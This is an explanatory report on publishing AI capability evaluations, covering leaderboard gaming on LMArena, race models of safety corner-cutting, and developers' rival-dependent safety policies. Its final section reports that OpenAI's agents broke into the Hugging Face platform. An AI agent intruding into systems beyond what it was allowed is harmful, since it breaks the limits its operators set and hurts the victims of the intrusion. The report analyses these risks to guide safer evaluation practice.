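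Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models to measure how much a developer could gain from luck alone. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. A model rated 17 points above another should win about 52.4% of votes against it, so a barely noticeable difference separated the copies by several places. Cohere also submitted two variants of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

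Private testing also gives developers data. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI's and Google's models each received about a fifth of all users' prompts through battles, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of Arena data and other data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

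LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of these findings. It says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It adds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an AI model, not by human voters. A defender of the paper could reply to this last point that ArenaHard results correlate strongly with Arena ratings. But that correlation might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many places a developer could gain on the real leaderboard.

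The main dispute is over how much private testing inflates a rating. The paper gives inconsistent figures. In one place it says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. Arena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

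The identical copies allow a rough check, since their ratings had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical models would initially score about 21 points too high. As each model received more votes, that excess would shrink toward Arena's estimate. Luck alone therefore probably adds much less than 50 or 100 points, but even 11 points could move a model up a few places where ratings are close.

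Arena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise lets a developer benefit from submitting the same model twice and keeping the better rating. Willison objected to an earlier reply from Arena because it didn't address the incentive to test many models and hide the weaker results. As a partial remedy, Arena proposed that if more than 10 variants had been in testing at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes can remove the effect of luck, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the variant that voters like most. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps developers find their best models. Llama 4 shows the problem with that view, because the version that did well with voters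 was not the one Meta released to the public.

Private testing can also make developers seem to be racing more than they are. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place on Arena. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place the next day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week and had probably been testing several variants in parallel. If so, the two companies were competing for first place partly by choosing when to reveal models they already had. Frequent changes at the top are poor evidence that anyone is building models faster.

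### Why developers keep tuning for the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a leaderboard can keep developers spending money on small gains. In the game, a benchmark designer first sets the rules of the test. Several developers then decide simultaneously how much effort to put into training that helps on that benchmark. Each developer's model has an underlying capability, which the other developers know but the designer doesn't.

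The designer ranks the models by score, and each developer receives a reward that depends only on its rank. Its payoff is

*U* = *R*(rank) − *c*(*e*),

where *R* is the reward, *e* is the extra effort and *c* is its cost. More effort raises the score, but each additional unit helps less. The designer wants the final ranking to match the models' underlying capabilities.

Suppose that developer A's model would score 62 without extra spending and developer B's would score 60. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and B can pass A by spending $1 million. B does so, and A spends a little to get back in front. They keep raising their spending to pass each other until B would have to spend more than $10 million to regain the lead. B then does best to spend nothing. A no longer needs to defend its lead, so it also cuts its spending to zero. B can now take first place for $1 million again.

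A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A and B never reach one. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists whenever some developer can pass the model directly above it for less than the extra reward. In any equilibrium, the weakest model finishes last, so its developer would waste any money it spent. The next developer is then already ahead of the weakest without spending anything, so it also spends nothing, and the same reasoning continues to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one where nobody spends anything, and it fails if even one developer could profit by overtaking the model directly above it.

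If there is an equilibrium, the AI models end up in the right order. The danger in this theoretical model is therefore more that the contest never settles than that it settles on a wrong ranking. The result applies only when developers choose fixed levels of effort, not when they choose at random.

The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the proof depends on how the effort needed to overtake a higher-ranked model compares with the reward. Chen and colleagues measured this effort in one example. They trained five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Starting with no such training, one of the models needed only 18 steps of eight examples each to overtake the next larger one. The researchers did not measure the reward, and without studies of what a higher rank is worth, nobody can say how many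 real leaderboards the proof applies to.

Overtaking a rival should take the least effort where models have similar scores. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. In Chen and colleagues' model, a smaller gap would increase the pressure to tune for the test, unless the reward for first place also fell as more models became nearly as good.

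They also analyze tune-before-test, a remedy from earlier research. Before running the benchmark, the designer trains every submitted model on the same practice tasks. This gives all the models most of the benefit of special preparation, so further preparation by a developer adds little. After 3,000 steps of such training in the Winogrande example, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the order, up from 18. Overtaking another model then takes more training than it is worth, so every developer does best by making no extra effort.

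The experiments stopped at 3,000 steps, so the larger number comes from extending a fitted curve more than a hundred times beyond the data. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the direction is plausible because the models' scores had begun to level off. A designer might also need far fewer than 3,000 steps. In another example, where a higher place is worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps would be enough, ignoring a constant factor.

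Tune-before-test requires the designer to pay for the training and to have enough access to train every model, which developers of closed models might refuse to give. The final score also partly reflects how well a model learns from practice tasks, which may not be what users want to know. A simpler defense is to keep the test questions secret. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, withholding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

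Chen and colleagues' result concerns the gaming of leaderboards. In their game, each model's underlying capability is fixed from the start, so developers can't choose to build a better model, release it sooner or shorten its safety tests. Tune-before-test leaves the reward for a high rank unchanged. If special preparation no longer improves a model's rank, a developer that wants to lead has to build a more capable model, and can put the money it would have spent on preparation towards that. Customers and investors might also follow a leaderboard more closely if they trusted it, which would make first place more valuable. A leaderboard that is harder to game could therefore give developers a stronger reason to race.

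## Whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Hurrying is dangerous mainly because of what a developer gives up to go faster. Outsiders can rarely observe that, so most work on this question uses mathematical models. In the best-known model, a disaster becomes more likely when competitors know more about each other's capabilities, which is an awkward result for evaluators. In later models, this result holds only in certain kinds of race, and in some of them secrecy is the greater danger.

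### A race decided by skill and corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

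In the model, *n* teams compete, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds one unit to a team's score whatever the value of *µ*, so capability usually decides the race when *µ* is large, and dropping precautions matters more when *µ* is small. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

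Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − *d*, which is the most it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. Overtaking pays only if

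*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With an enmity of 0.5, it produces these results:

| Gap between the teams | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
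| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a gap of 0.1, for example, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win, so winning is worth less than 0.1 to it. Losing to a leader with safety 0.2 is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the second team doesn't try to win.

Applying this to the institute's three developers requires knowing how much ground a developer gains by dropping its precautions. Suppose dropping all of them is worth 20 points on the institute's test. A's 2-point lead over B is then a gap of 0.1, and A keeps only a fifth of full safety. If B didn't exist, A would lead C by 21 points and could take every precaution. In this model, revealing the standings is therefore dangerous when they are close. But if dropping every precaution were worth only 4 points, the same 2-point lead would be a gap of 0.5, and A would be fully safe.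 Nobody has measured how much real developers gain by dropping precautions.

### When public information is worse than private information

Armstrong and colleagues compare public information with two other cases. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again capped at 1.

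With private information, each team knows only its own capability. In a two-team race, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway, while weaker teams take more risks for a chance of winning.

The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give:

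| *µ* (importance of skill) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the model, a race is always safest when no developer knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, but developers can't return to that state. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A developer that runs capability evaluations on its own models is already in the private-information case, where each developer knows only its own capabilities, even if it publishes nothing.

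The choice between private and public information depends on *µ*. With private information, a weak team wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of *µ*. With public information, the danger comes from two teams being close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to *µ*. Public information therefore becomes the worse case once skill matters enough. When enmity is about 0.62 or less, this happens exactly when

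*µ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*),

which is 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5. For higher enmity, the switch comes at the value of *µ* that solves 2*µ*³ − 3(1 + *e*)*µ*² + 3*e*(1 + *e*)*µ* − *e*²(1 + *e*) = 0. That value falls to 1 when enmity is 1. Between fairly friendly rivals, public information is safer over a wide range. At an enmity of 0.1, it becomes the worse case only when *µ* is above about 4.

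More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 23% to 45%, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects to be worse off if it succeeds.

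### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their two-player version, a player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *lead*)),

where *lead* is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As *m* grows, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the leader's safety approaches *d*/*e*.

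Luck matters most for close rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two exactly equal teams that know they are equal abandon all precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs imply that each of them keeps a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5:

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a 0.1 lead wins | Safety of two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.4 |
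| 40 | 98% | 0.1 |

If a small lead barely changes who wins, cutting a few precautions isn't worth the added risk of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities may make a race more dangerous, if rivals learn that they are close and cut corners, or safer, if they learn that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities increases the risk once decisiveness, *m*, is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, but a team that drops every precaution beats an equally skilled, fully careful rival 99.8% of the time.

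In this example, however, the two risks are nearly equal, and with no luck the formulas above give about 49% in both cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues also state a condition for public information to be worse when there is no luck, but they print (1 + *e*) cubed where their own limiting strategies give (1 + *e*) squared. At an enmity of 0.5, the printed condition would mean that public information becomes worse at *µ* = 2.42 instead of 1.67, but the table shows that it is already worse at *µ* = 2.

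Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force came to expect hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented this buildup, but it sped up the satellite race. The launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviet satellite program was further along than American leaders had thought, and the United States accelerated its own program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show how each effect could work, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

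Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key fission results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government spent far more on the bomb, and scientists began to keep their work secret. If AI follows this pattern, publishing capabilities would become riskier as developers grow more certain about what works.

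In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about which research will succeed. But the companies could equally be investing in safety because enmity between them is low or because precautions slow them down only a little.

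Leaderboards may make competition more decisive by turning small differences in score into differences in rank. A table that lists A's 62 above B's 60 puts A first, even though the test results leave roughly a one in three chance that B is better. If customers and investors reward first place itself, a developer with a tiny lead gets the whole reward. A small lead is worth much less if they treat the top few models as interchangeable, as the usage data partly suggest.

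### What the models leave out

In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a developer in second or third place can also release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Each player then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Unless the cap applies, safety is a quarter lower than in the basic version when no one knows anyone's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the two players are weighted equally. In their simulations, the risk of disaster also rises under public information.

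The severity of a possible catastrophe also affects whether states race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are evenly matched. But both pause out of self-interest if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and uncertainty about the technology makes pausing sensible in a wider range of cases.

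In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −3, the difference between winning and losing is a quarter of the difference between winning and disaster, so *e* is 0.25. The leader then needs a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5 to be fully safe. If luck plays a part in the race, equal rivals stay fully safe up to a decisiveness of 8 instead of 4. Without luck, exactly equal rivals still abandon all precautions, however bad the disaster would be.

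Revealing a moderate gap between rivals could be more dangerous than revealing a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky technology. In its model, a highly adversarial state that is fairly close behind will gamble to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Experimental evidence also casts doubt on whether players who learn they are behind will ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. In 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. After both players had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead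 lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, after the tests planned in advance had found nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the level of risk, not what players could see, so their experiment can't show whether hiding the positions would have helped.

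In all the models of a single race, a team knows a capability either exactly or not at all, but a real evaluation gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about 6 points behind to 10 points ahead. If 20 points equal one unit of capability, A and B could be level or half a unit apart. At an enmity of 0.5, that is the difference between no safety and full safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement but don't analyze it.

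### When the race continues

Rivals can't cooperate in a race with a single finish line, because nobody can respond later to what a rival did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a contest without a finish line. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

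The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, *β* the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and *λ* a measure of the disaster risk from racing. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing. Between those values, they can sustain either. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

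Secrecy does harm when the risk is moderate. Suppose each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly goes to full speed while its rival keeps to the slower pace *g* builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can react. If the delay is too long, firms gain by cheating and pacing fails. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would make no difference where the risk is too low for pacing to work at all, or so high that pacing works despite long delays.

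Knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners in a single contest. In this continuing contest, however, evenly matched firms hold back together as long as they aren't too far ahead of safety research, since seeing a rival hold back gives a firm a reason to do the same. A leader may even wait for its rival to catch up.

But more transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development permanently but aren't sure their rival would ever stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. When each firm has moderate trust in the other, faster news can at first make matters worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels even faster.

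Armstrong and colleagues model what happens when a team knows how far ahead or behind it is, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly model what happens when a firm can check whether its rival is slowing down. A leaderboard of released AI models reveals a lot about who is ahead but little about whether a rival is slowing down.

### What a format would have to hide, and from whom

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most dependable way to reduce the risk is to lower enmity, which helps whatever the teams know. For commercial developers, enmity depends partly on how much they lose in customers, investment and recruits when a rival leads. A format that hides narrow leads from customers, investors and potential recruits could therefore reduce the danger even if A and B knew their exact scores. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the reward for leading comes from the published rank, and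 nobody has measured that.

Hiding information from rivals reduces risk in fewer cases, when the race is decisive, skill matters a lot and enmity is fairly high. In those cases, the results must be presented so that A and B don't learn they are close. Removing the names isn't enough, since B knows its own score of 60 and would see an unnamed 62. Withholding only the small gaps also fails, because developers would take a missing figure to mean that the race is close. The publisher would have to apply the same rule to large and small gaps, and would sometimes hide a large gap that might have persuaded a developer to ease off.

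A reporting format also can't hide what developers can find out for themselves. They can run a rival's released model on their own tests, as OpenAI apparently did with Gemini 3. Hiding scores should matter more for unreleased systems and for tests that only the evaluator can run, such as the institute's test of hazardous skills.

The continuing-race models give a reason to reveal whether developers are holding back, because developers that are trying to do so together need prompt and credible information about whether the others are too, including inside their laboratories. An evaluator could confirm that a developer has stayed within an agreed limit without publishing its score or rank.

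The single-race models therefore favor telling C that it is well behind and telling A and B nothing about the 2-point gap between them. None of the models gives a reason to keep the government from learning that A and B have passed 50. A single public report can't easily do all of this, because A and B will read it too.

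## Who needs which information from a capability evaluation

A published score is useful to people only if it might change what they do. A government might restrict a system after reading the results, and a buyer might switch suppliers. Informational value measures how much better off a reader expects to be by choosing after reading a report instead of without it:

*V* = E[max E(*u* | *a*, report)] − max E(*u* | *a*)

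Here *a* is an action, *u* is how well things turn out for the reader, E is a probability-weighted average, and "max" means the reader picks the best available action. If the reader would pick the same action whatever the report contained, the two terms are equal and the report is worth nothing to that reader.

### What detail is worth to a lone reader

Suppose the government in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that some system is above 50. Emergency measures would cost $10 million, and doing nothing while a system is above 50 would cost $40 million on average. Without a test, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million, so the government takes the measures and pays $10 million. If it could reliably learn whether any system is above 50, it would take the measures only when needed. This would cut its expected cost to $5 million, so the information is worth $5 million. Learning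 that A is 2 points ahead of B would add no value, because the government would make the same decision without it.

With these costs, the government should act whenever the chance that some system is above 50 is more than 25%. A's score of 62 is four standard errors above the line, so the best score alone settles the matter. Closer to the line, it might not. If the best system scored 47 and the others were far behind, the chance that its true ability is above 50 would be about 16%, and the government would wait. If a second system also scored 47, the chance that at least one of them is above 50 would be about 29%, and the government would act. (This assumes independent errors of 3 points and no other evidence about the systems.)

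In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. A report meets this standard if its reader could produce the other report from it by deleting names, rounding scores or adding random noise. The reader can always ignore the extra detail, so removing it never helps a lone decision-maker, and it does no harm if the best choice doesn't depend on that detail. Blackwell also proved that if one report is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a coarser or noisier version of it.

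Blackwell's comparison puts the institute's five formats in a partial order. The ranked and alphabetical lists contain the same information, so any difference in their effects must come from how people read them. The anonymized report contains less than either list, and the best result contains less still. The bands also contain less than the full list, but they can't be ranked against the anonymized report. A buyer would prefer the bands because they have names, while a researcher studying how far apart systems are would prefer the anonymized report's exact scores.

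Blackwell assumed a reader who uses information well, but a company that pays far more for A's system because of a 2-point lead might have done better with less detail.

### When other people read the same report

Suppose publishing the exact scores would lead B to drop some precautions, adding $6 million to the harm the government expects. The government gains $5 million from knowing that a system has passed 50 but loses $6 million through B's reaction, so it ends up $1 million worse off than if nobody had run the test. Either a public statement that some system has passed 50 or a private report containing every score would have kept the $5 million gain without revealing the gap to B.

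Whatever B does, the government still chooses better with more detail. But publication has changed the situation the government faces, and Blackwell's comparison assumes a fixed situation. The race models give conditions under which a reaction like B's would occur.

Sending the report privately doesn't always solve the problem, because developers would still have a reason to score low on purpose if the government restricts systems that score above 50. That incentive makes the scores less reliable. Reactions can also be helpful, since a developer that expects legislators and journalists to learn that its system passed 50 may strengthen its safeguards before anyone tells it to.

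### What each audience has to decide

| Reader | Decision | Needs | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government watching for danger | Whether to prepare or legislate | Best score, its error and the trend | Names |
| Regulator acting against A | Whether to restrict A's system | A's result and how the institute got it | A's rank |
| Buyer | Which system to use | Names and approximate scores | The order of near-equals |
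| Researcher | Whether the test is sound and what drives progress | Results for each task and system version | Ranks |
| Public | What to expect, and what to ask of politicians | What the best systems can do and how fast this is changing | Exact scores |
| Developer | What precautions its own system needs | Its own results in detail | Rivals' exact scores |

The regulator may need more than A's result if A challenges the restriction. A court could ask why the regulator had not restricted B, and the regulator would then have to know that B had also passed 50. It still wouldn't need to know which of them was ahead. The public needs developers' names to hold a developer to a promise, such as adding safeguards once its system passes 50.

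Researchers need the most detail. To calculate the margin of error on the difference between two systems' scores, they need to know how each system did on the same tasks, which they can't work out from the two averages. Records of what a system did on each task can also show that it failed because a tool was broken rather than because it lacked the skill. But researchers can often get this material under a confidentiality agreement, so their needs don't determine what the public report should contain.

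Buyers are harder to accommodate. Suppose a company that defends software values each point of a system's score at $1,000, and all three systems cost the same. If the company chose at random, it would get an average score of 54.3. If it saw names and exact scores, it would choose A, which scored 62, and gain about $7,700 over a random choice. If it saw names and bands, it would know only to avoid C. Choosing between A and B at random would get it an average score of 61, a gain of about $6,700, or 87% of the gain from exact scores. The bands would be worth much less to the company if A had scored 74 and B 50, since those scores also fall in the same band.

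A company choosing between AI systems can't use an anonymized report unless it can work out which system is which. But losing customers is one of the main ways a rival's lead hurts a developer. If developer B scores below developer A, giving named scores only to buyers wouldn't reduce the pressure on B, because B would lose the same customers. Telling buyers instead that A and B are about equally good might remove some of that pressure, and most buyers would be little worse off.

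### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers also need information about rivals because parts of their own safety policies depend on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) requires strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons. OpenAI may lower this requirement if another developer releases a system with High capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

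Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. If every developer followed such a rule, none could start a decline, because each would have to stay above the developer it was responding to. But if one careless developer didn't follow it, the rule could let all the others drop to just above that developer's level, as long as they judged that this added little risk.

The clause may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

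Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, depends on rivals more explicitly. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has kept some plans that it will follow regardless, and added three commitments that depend on competitors:

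- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
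- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A highly capable model here is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

Missing information has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it can relax its safeguards, so without that information they stay in place. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. This commitment doesn't apply in those cases, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

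Neither policy requires a leaderboard. To apply its clause, OpenAI needs to know whether a named system has passed a fixed level of capability and how well its developer has protected it. If the system is already on the market, OpenAI can test the capability itself. Anthropic's first commitment depends on developers' relative standing, but it concerns models that competitors haven't finished. A's 2-point lead over B wouldn't trigger it even if those were the relevant scores. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is closer to what Anthropic would need, because it found that the model was clearly behind the frontier, but it covered cyber skills rather than automated research.

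A developer that judges its own lead has an incentive to see its rivals as close, because it then has no duty to delay. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its old policy. Reaching a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. An outside evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models could judge the lead instead. It would only have to tell Anthropic whether Anthropic was clearly ahead, and would not have to share any scores.

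Developers have recently begun to publish some internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular uses. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed "common limits," based partly on this measure, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI behavior. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but noted drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

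Enforcing a common limit doesn't require knowing how developers rank, but it does require comparable numbers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two equally good models have a total loss of 900 on the same passage, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 1,200 has 0.75. Ranking them by loss per token would put the second well ahead, even though they are equally good.

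### Christiano's case for publishing

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing information about AI capabilities makes the world safer even if it also speeds up AI. The center had a team testing how well language models could work as agents, and he was encouraging it to publish more of its test tasks, methods and results.

In Christiano's view, better understanding helps mostly by making people less likely to be taken by surprise. A developer that underestimates its own system may spend too little on security, or rely on precautions that the system can get around. Unless a major accident happens first, governments' response to dangerous capabilities will depend largely on what they have learned about them. Clear evidence also makes reckless positions harder to defend. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could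 cut the risk by tens of percent.

He expected the downsides to be much smaller. The people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that winning over a few more would add little. Those who worked with language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so publication would mostly inform outsiders. Recent progress had also come mainly from larger scale and more efficient training, which didn't depend much on detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do.

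Christiano also argued that earlier investment uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would delay later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a later day is worth twice as much for safety research, in which case the loss and the gain cancel out. Overall, he put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration, and called this a wild guess.

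Even if that ratio is right, it applies to publication as a whole and doesn't justify publishing every detail. Suppose publication does 1 unit of harm and 5 to 10 units of good, and that names and ranks account for half of the harm but only a twentieth of the good. They then do 0.5 units of harm and 0.25 to 0.5 units of good, so the publisher should probably leave them out. Those shares are invented, but most of Christiano's reasons concern how capable AI is, which governments and the public can learn without a ranking. One reply to him proposed publishing only the best score on each task.

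Other critics think capability evaluations do net harm by default, because developers can optimize against them. A developer that can run a test as often as it likes can check after every change whether its system has improved. These critics think evaluators should, at a minimum, never give developers direct access to the test. A defender of publication asked whether critics would also want AI companies to stop disclosing what their systems can do. The critic replied that spreading existing knowledge is different from creating a new, easily repeated measurement that developers can optimize against, but conceded that the objection is weaker where companies already have the information.

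This objection mainly concerns access to the test. An institute that keeps its tasks secret and reports one score per release gives developers far less information than one that publishes its tasks, and it can tell the government just as much. Secrecy does less to address another worry of Christiano's critics, which is that developers might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities to show that their model is the most capable.

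### Which of his premises still hold in 2026

Christiano's premise that knowledge of capabilities leads to precautions still looks sound. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that accident may have prompted the change as much as the measurement did. Christiano had made an exception for such accidents. Now that one has happened, governments and developers depend less on evaluations to learn that there is a danger, though they still need them to judge how large it is.

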